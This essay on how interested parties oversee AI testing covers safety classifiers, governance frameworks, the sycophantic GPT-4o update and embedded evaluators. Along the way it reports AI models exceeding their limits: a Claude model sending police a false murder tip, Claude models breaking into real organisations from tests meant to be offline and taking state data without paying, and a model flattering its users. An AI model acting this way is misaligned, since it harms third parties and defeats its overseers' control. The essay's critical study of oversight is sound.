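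Many users eventually stop approving an AI agent's actions one at a time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and intervening when needed, which may be a better use of their attention. Many of those interruptions presumably corrected the work for reasons unrelated to safety.

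In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model does much of the checking and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. In the company's tests, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Using the checker removes the user's personal stake, such as a deadline, from the decision, but the company still has a stake because it sells the agent and decides how many interruptions its customers will tolerate.

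### The false murder tip

Nobody approves each action in a large automated evaluation, so stopping a run depends on someone noticing that it has gone wrong. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

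The tip claimed a possible sighting of someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator. Anthropic couldn't have counted on a spam filter catching the tip when it sent a model to random websites.

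Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October. Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip. Anthropic might reasonably have needed a few days to confirm what had happened, but it could have warned the police before finishing its review.

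If nobody was reading the logs in time, an evaluator with no interest in the results would have missed the tip too, so the evaluators' own stakes don't explain the delay. But the company chose to run the evaluation on live websites before it had monitoring that could catch such an action, much as Uber put one operator in each car without regularly checking the recordings. A company that wants results will be tempted to put off monitoring.

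Within a week of the false tip, and still unaware of it, Anthropic discovered a more serious monitoring failure. It disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. The earliest incident happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment, knew that the connection was open. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

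Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had led to the break-ins. A supervisor who had read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and more people reading at random would have helped very little. An automatic alarm for unexpected internet traffic could have caught the problem on the first day. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped.

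The company halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, before it had confirmed a single break-in. This was a sensible response to incomplete evidence, and better than that of the staff in Rennes who gave the next morning's dose. The company hadn't stopped sooner because, for months, nobody knew there was a problem.

During the runs, only the models could have stopped in time. One stopped after concluding that its target was real, but an older model recognised the same thing and continued. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three incidents. In any case, a model's willingness to stop can't be the main safeguard, because it is one of the things an evaluation has to test.

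### Who turned off the internet?

Over the following month, Anthropic gave an automated system the power to halt a run. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. Like the computers that can destroy a rocket in flight, it acts without waiting for a decision from someone who wants the test to continue.

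The choice of what to look for still matters. The evaluation that produced the police tip ran on live websites by design, so a rule against unexpected internet access would probably not have stopped it. Anthropic began reviewing past activity in July and found that case and others.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of model behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms and accessing restricted data. Some cases involved websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

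Anthropic itself suspended live internet access, set the condition for restoring it, and will judge whether its systems meet that condition. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the report when it tested them. This check is necessary but easy, because the engineers already knew what those cases looked like. A harder test would use actions they had never seen. Evaluations are less realistic without the live internet, so the teams that run them have a reason to want access back soon.

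The suspension covered evaluations, but some of the October cases came from ordinary work. During a researcher's statistics project, for example, Claude Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without paying the agency's fee. A researcher who receives the data she asked for has little reason to wonder how the agent got it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. This takes some of the oversight away from the person who wants the task done.

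Anthropic also had to classify its own incidents. In July it considered the three break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. By September it had identified two recurring alignment problems in the same incidents: Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's first assessment had been too favorable to its own product. The company deserves credit for correcting it publicly within six weeks; NASA took more than a year to reclassify the Starliner flight.

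### Who approves a new model?

An evaluation team can halt its own runs, but it usually can't stop the company from training or releasing a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for those decisions. The table compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, with the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

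| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the risks, with some outside reviewers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive or another designated leader | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Internal governance councils | Google's management; the framework names no separate body |

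The people who decide all work for the company that wants the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer administers the company's scaling policy and must agree to important decisions, so a second person has to approve them. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder with a stake in the company's success. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads one of Google DeepMind's councils. Founders may understand the models and their dangers better than almost anyone, and both companies may have chosen them for that reason. Still, a second approver adds less protection when both approvers want the same result.

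OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the leadership can accept or reject it, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. In 2024 the company said that the board's safety committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. This is the strongest formal power to stop in the three frameworks, but its use depends on what the committee is told. The officials who approved the Challenger launch could also have stopped it, but nobody told them about the engineers' objection.

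At Anthropic, the ability to overrule the chief executive comes mainly from the board's ordinary powers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. This gives the board some independence in its appointment, which Google DeepMind's councils lack. But the board may be reluctant to dismiss the chief executive over a single training run.

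The companies can also change the conditions under which they promised to stop. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards then available. In 2026 the company rewrote the policy and, according to *Time*, promised to delay development only if it both considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

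A serious argument for this is that stopping may prevent very little if a less careful company would build the same model a month later. The earlier calculation of when a driver should stop assumed that stopping prevents the accident. But every company can make this argument about its rivals, and each is a poor judge of whether they are less careful. Henry and Ottaviani's model is also a reason to worry about revisions, because a standard that the sponsor can rewrite during the research loses much of the benefit of being fixed in advance.

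### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI's leaders had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The numbers were encouraging, but some testers had doubts. The company released the update on 25 April. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they seemed to want to hear. It sometimes encouraged their anger or supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

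OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The results had looked good in automated tests and in an *A/B test*, in which some users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The leaders considered holding the update back over these subjective doubts, but launched it because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

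The user data was less reassuring than it looked, because people tend to like flattery and a flattering model should do well in a test of user approval. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the fault. The testers had the only evidence from a different source, but OpenAI gave it less weight than the user data because the testers couldn't quantify it.

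Roger Boisjoly had the same difficulty on the night before the Challenger launch, though far less was at risk with GPT-4o. The testers' sense that the model was "slightly off" was also weak evidence. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o's personality several times before, and a company that stopped for every vague complaint would release very little. But a few more days of testing would have done little harm, and the leaders could have used them to ask the testers what felt wrong.

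OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them perfectly and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let some users try updates earlier. The new rule moves part of the burden of proof from the testers to those who want to launch. But the same leaders still decide whether a doubt is serious enough to block a launch, and outsiders can't easily tell how often they have used the rule because a blocked launch normally isn't made public.

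### Can an interested company restrain itself?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

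The delay is good evidence that a company with a stake in a test will sometimes stop it voluntarily. Anthropic gave up time in a competitive market without being forced to. It had also paused some work earlier in the year. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. Axios also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both pausing or slowing some work, but neither was stopping altogether.

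The November delay may have had little effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay affected one large training run while Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, which helps explain the difference.

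The estimate measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, but a company might make them safer without postponing them. If Anthropic spends the six weeks fixing a weakness that would have let someone steal the model, the delay could be worth far more than three days. However, nobody outside the company can extend the delay if the security work is unfinished in January.

Amodei also chose the date, the length and the work that would continue, so he could choose a delay that Anthropic could tolerate. Stopping would be harder if Anthropic's safety staff wanted to stop a training run but its leaders wanted to continue, with a rival about to release a better model. The November decision is little evidence of what would happen then, because the person with the power to stop already wanted to.

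Two employees who thought their companies were not careful enough had already left that autumn. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

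People who give up a well-paid job to make a complaint probably believe it, which makes their statements more credible than a company's praise for its own culture. Their belief could still be mistaken, and two resignations are too few to show what employees across two large companies think. Colleagues who disagreed with them had less reason to speak publicly.

Resigning is also a poor way to stop a test. Robbie Miller left Uber three days after he warned its executives, and the company kept testing its cars. Someone who resigns can alert the public, but loses access to the evidence and any influence over the next decision. If the employees with the strongest doubts are the most likely to leave, those who remain will be more inclined to approve risky tests, even if the company's formal rules stay the same.

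### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, education and some kinds of policing. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

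These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, Article 14 will have limited force inside an AI company, because the Act largely exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and a general-purpose model such as Claude is not automatically a high-risk system.

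Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider, which develops the system, must make oversight possible, while the deployer, which uses it, must appoint competent people to oversee it. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias named in the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that no earlier EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

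Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias also has causes in the overseer's motivation and workplace, which the provider doesn't control. The provider has even less control over the overseer's stake in the outcome. The company deploying the system sets her bonus, workload and promotion prospects, and the provider may never meet her. Deployers must give overseers the necessary authority, but neither deployers nor providers have to make sure that an overseer's pay and career don't depend on letting the system run. Oversight by an employee with a working stop button, good training and a bonus for every completed case could satisfy Article 14.

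Enforcement would be difficult even if the law did mention such stakes. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because often nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided. The same applies to a conflict of interest. A rule about who may pay or promote an overseer would be easier to enforce than one about the overseer's state of mind, since an inspector could check compliance by reading a contract.

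Some people who work with AI already feel pressure to move quickly. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports discussions with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about how their industries assess AI systems. Thirteen described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering or reducing the risks, and six described a conflict between fairness and profit. The researchers found the participants through their own professional networks, so these numbers don't represent the industry as a whole, but they suggest that employers can't be relied on to give overseers the independence that the law leaves out.

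Article 14 comes closest to requiring a second opinion in its rule on *remote biometric identification*, identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each misses one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, one false match in a hundred will get past both. But if they miss the same ones, perhaps because their supervisor wants an arrest, one in ten will get through.

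The Act doesn't require the two people to be independent of each other or of their employer. Under its explanatory text, they may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and an automatic record of their separate checks may be enough. EU or national law can also waive the rule where it would be disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely to use the technology.

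## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI companies?

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. A month later OpenAI announced agreements to let people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire observe its work. These *embedded evaluators* don't work for the AI company, so they lack the most obvious stakes of the engineers and executives who decide whether a test goes ahead. But they depend on the company for access to everything they examine and for permission to return.

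### Why evaluators moved inside

Outside groups used to do most of their testing shortly before a model's release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of deception and hacking, among other things. These tests can catch a fault before the public encounters it, but the company's own staff may have started using the model long before then.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, when the model might run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and a tester who receives only the model can't inspect those procedures.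 Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

METR had argued since January 2025 that testing before release was an inadequate way to manage these risks. The argument became much more pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose too early in development for any test of the final model to have caught it.

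In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give embedded evaluators continuing access, comparing them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies also agreed to outside evaluation under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of pledges by AI companies.

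### What the evaluators asked for

Within a week of Altman's promise, more than 100 researchers signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

The signatories want evaluators to control their own reports and to disclose conflicts of interest. An AI company should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. It should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them tell the public where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

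The letter calls for evaluators to have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. The company could remove information from a report only temporarily, and only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators would also need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

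None of these conditions would let an evaluator stop a test. The closest is the right to communicate promptly and without filtering with the company's board, which could stop one. The signatories describe their list as a minimum, and demanding the power to stop tests might have ended the discussion before any evaluator gained access. Some signatories had a stake in the outcome because they worked for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which evaluate AI models and would benefit from better access, though they signed in a personal capacity.

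The letter gives AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluations, as an example of how to put such conditions into practice. The standard includes a checklist in which evaluators record the terms they worked under. Two of the standard's requirements are that the company being assessed had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted the standard early. A checklist can't make an evaluator independent, but it helps readers tell whether a clean result came from an unrestricted test or from one the company had restricted.

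### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, and can require certain redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

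OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate subject, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug their training.

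Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the contract terms, so several details in the table's last column apply only to Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and must approve each Transluce employee who takes part |
| Funding | METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace |
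| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed models, records and staff; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay; Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Duration | Continuing, under Amodei's September pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research, and one training run for METR's first phase |
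| If a test looks dangerous | METR can publish its assessment | Assessors can publish within these limits; Transluce also gives its full findings to a board committee |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging of these terms. Evaluators began working inside AI companies because serious risks can arise before a model is released. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, but its public report can cover only models that OpenAI has already released. Outsiders could already test released models, but they couldn't see the models' raw reasoning or OpenAI's unpublished evaluations. Transluce will be able to read both.

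OpenAI's right to approve staff is easier to defend, because evaluators will see valuable secrets and the company needs to know they won't leak them. OpenAI can screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It could also use this power to keep out an unusually demanding evaluator, and the public would have trouble telling which reason it had. Transluce has promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI approves or declines, but the promise doesn't cover rejected staff.

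A delay before publication can also be reasonable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the company's principles is time to fix problems before findings become public. If an evaluator discovers a way to break into OpenAI's systems, publishing it immediately would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a model is too dangerous to use, because the company could keep using the model in the meantime.

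How an evaluator's arrangement with a company will end affects the evaluator while the work is still under way. Transluce begins a six-week assessment in early December. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller one in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while it negotiates access for its second.

### How much can OpenAI's assessors see?

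Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the four assessors are credible. But Mowshowitz argues that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise, and worries that OpenAI now mentions only its commitments under the White House accord.

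If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx also objects that none of the assessors can read the messages staff send each other on OpenAI's internal Slack.

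An employee who has doubts about a test will probably hesitate to share them with an outside evaluator if a company representative has to take part in the conversation. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator were similarly worried about reporting that they had been pressured. Evaluators who rely on written records may miss such pressure, because people can be pressured without an explicit order.

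Apollo Research also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a single employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the information was.

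OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was providing deep access to the tools and models most important for the safety claims under review. That may be true for the agreed questions, but the important problem could lie outside them.

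Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, search the records and run experiments, but only on the training run they have agreed to examine. Suppose one of a company's ten large training runs contains a serious problem. An evaluator that examined one run at random would have a 10% chance of finding the problem, even if it never missed a problem in a run it examined. OpenAI's largest run is probably a better choice than a random one, so METR's chances should be higher, but METR would still learn little about the other nine from a clean result.

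Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company that has discussed buying its evaluator has an unusual kind of influence over it.

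### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the first substantial evidence of how much an evaluator with deep access can tell the public. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development. If models begin to do most of this work, their abilities could advance faster than the company or anyone else can check them.

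Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October. Most of that period came before Anthropic announced its embedded arrangement, so the assessment is a better test of the redaction terms than of working inside the company every day. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. It got better access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

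Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In METR's main analysis, a composite of many benchmark scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

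METR's subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

Readers can examine much of this reasoning, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

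Anthropic's reason is plausible. Publishing a technique that lets one company build dangerous models faster could lead others to do the same, which would leave the public worse off. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

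The contract alone is a poor guide to how much the public will learn. In an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, but Anthropic removed nothing. Their review was based solely on the company's internal risk report, whereas the November assessment drew on a great deal of other private evidence. Greater access gave METR better grounds for its conclusions, but it also meant there was more material Anthropic could remove.

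METR did use its position to challenge Anthropic. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

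The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it could matter if crossing a threshold has consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an outside reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

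### Donors, friends and job offers

METR's connections to AI companies matter more because not everyone can check its evidence, so readers have to trust its judgement. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators, examines these connections in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed oil companies.

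The comparison is fair with respect to public trust. It doesn't show that a donor has changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says the argument is about the structure, not about anyone's intentions. An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies has to find it elsewhere, and people who made fortunes in technology are among those most willing to pay. The strength of the conflict depends on whether the donor still holds shares, how much of the budget the donor supplies and whether the evaluator could survive without that money.

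Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces METR's funding. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the charity now called Coefficient Giving. The charity's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR later received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the research organisation RAND. Gyges suspects that the charity always intended this money for METR, but admits there is no proof.

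METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free *tokens*, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Gyges points out that these could be worth millions of dollars. METR discloses that it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so free use for that purpose creates little conflict. Free use for the evaluator's other work is closer to a payment, because the evaluator would otherwise have to buy it.

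METR also disclosed the social ties that Gyges considers most serious. Some of its staff have strong social connections with employees of AI companies, and METR works in a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Friendship can influence someone who has no money at stake, and it may be harder to notice than a payment. But excluding everyone with friends at an AI company would probably rule out many of the people who understand how its models work. Organisers of clinical trials face the same difficulty when they recruit experts from a small medical field.

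*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) looks for gaps in AEF-1. The checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. One member of METR's team for the November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed this, but it could still truthfully answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

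Disclosing a conflict of interest is better than staying silent about it, but the evaluator still has the same reasons to please the company, and in the coin-jar experiments disclosure made biased advice worse. Removing the person with the conflict from the assessment would have been simple. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods as well as conflict disclosures. A ban on joining the company for some time after an assessment would do more to limit the influence of possible job offers than a checklist or a footnote.

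AEF-1 also doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling a company's evaluator. A competitor's stake could make an evaluator too harsh, which would be a conflict of interest as well. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

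Future access is harder to regulate than jobs or investments. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't prevent a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. An evaluator might lose the next invitation for publishing a harsh finding that turns out to be wrong, but may never face consequences for being too lenient, especially if the evidence of the mistake remains redacted. This can affect the evaluator's judgement even if the company never threatens anyone.

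METR's record is somewhat reassuring, and suggests that its friendships have not stopped it from challenging AI companies. METR (2026) said in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR has also reported new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. It secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it could probably pay its staff for some time even if a company denied it access. But Anthropic could publish all of METR's criticisms and continue its work, so they show less about how either organization would behave if METR concluded that a training run had to stop.

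Apollo Research relies on a different safeguard, the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its own work, which it calls *meta-transparency*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affected its conclusions. Apollo still argues that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, which the pilot doesn't provide. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, so its six evaluators will know OpenAI's methods well and may also be used to OpenAI's way of seeing things.

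### Independent judgement and the power to act

METR has a fair amount of independent judgement in its work at Anthropic, though its social ties and need for future access weaken that independence. It controls its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic can't suppress a report. But METR's job is to assess risks and publish the results, and Anthropic decides what to do next. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

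Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the complaint. The objection about staffing still has some force, since METR had about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. When Anthropic searched for escapes from its cybersecurity tests, it had to review 141,006 runs. Six people who each read 100 runs a day would need about 235 working days. Embedded evaluators can use software to search, but someone has to decide what to search for and investigate the results.

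Publication can put pressure on a company. According to NPR, METR's November assessment prompted new calls to regulate AI that builds more powerful AI. But publication is a slow way to stop anything. METR did not publish its view of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July until 5 November, 113 days later. If those models had been dangerous, Anthropic would have needed to act on a private warning long before then.

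At OpenAI, METR and Apollo Research are similarly free to reach their own conclusions, but about a narrower set of questions. Goodfire has a weaker claim to independence because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Yet it may be the assessor most likely to affect a training run in progress, since its findings go to the people who can change the run. An evaluator strictly separated from those researchers might give a more credible verdict, but deliver it after the run had finished.

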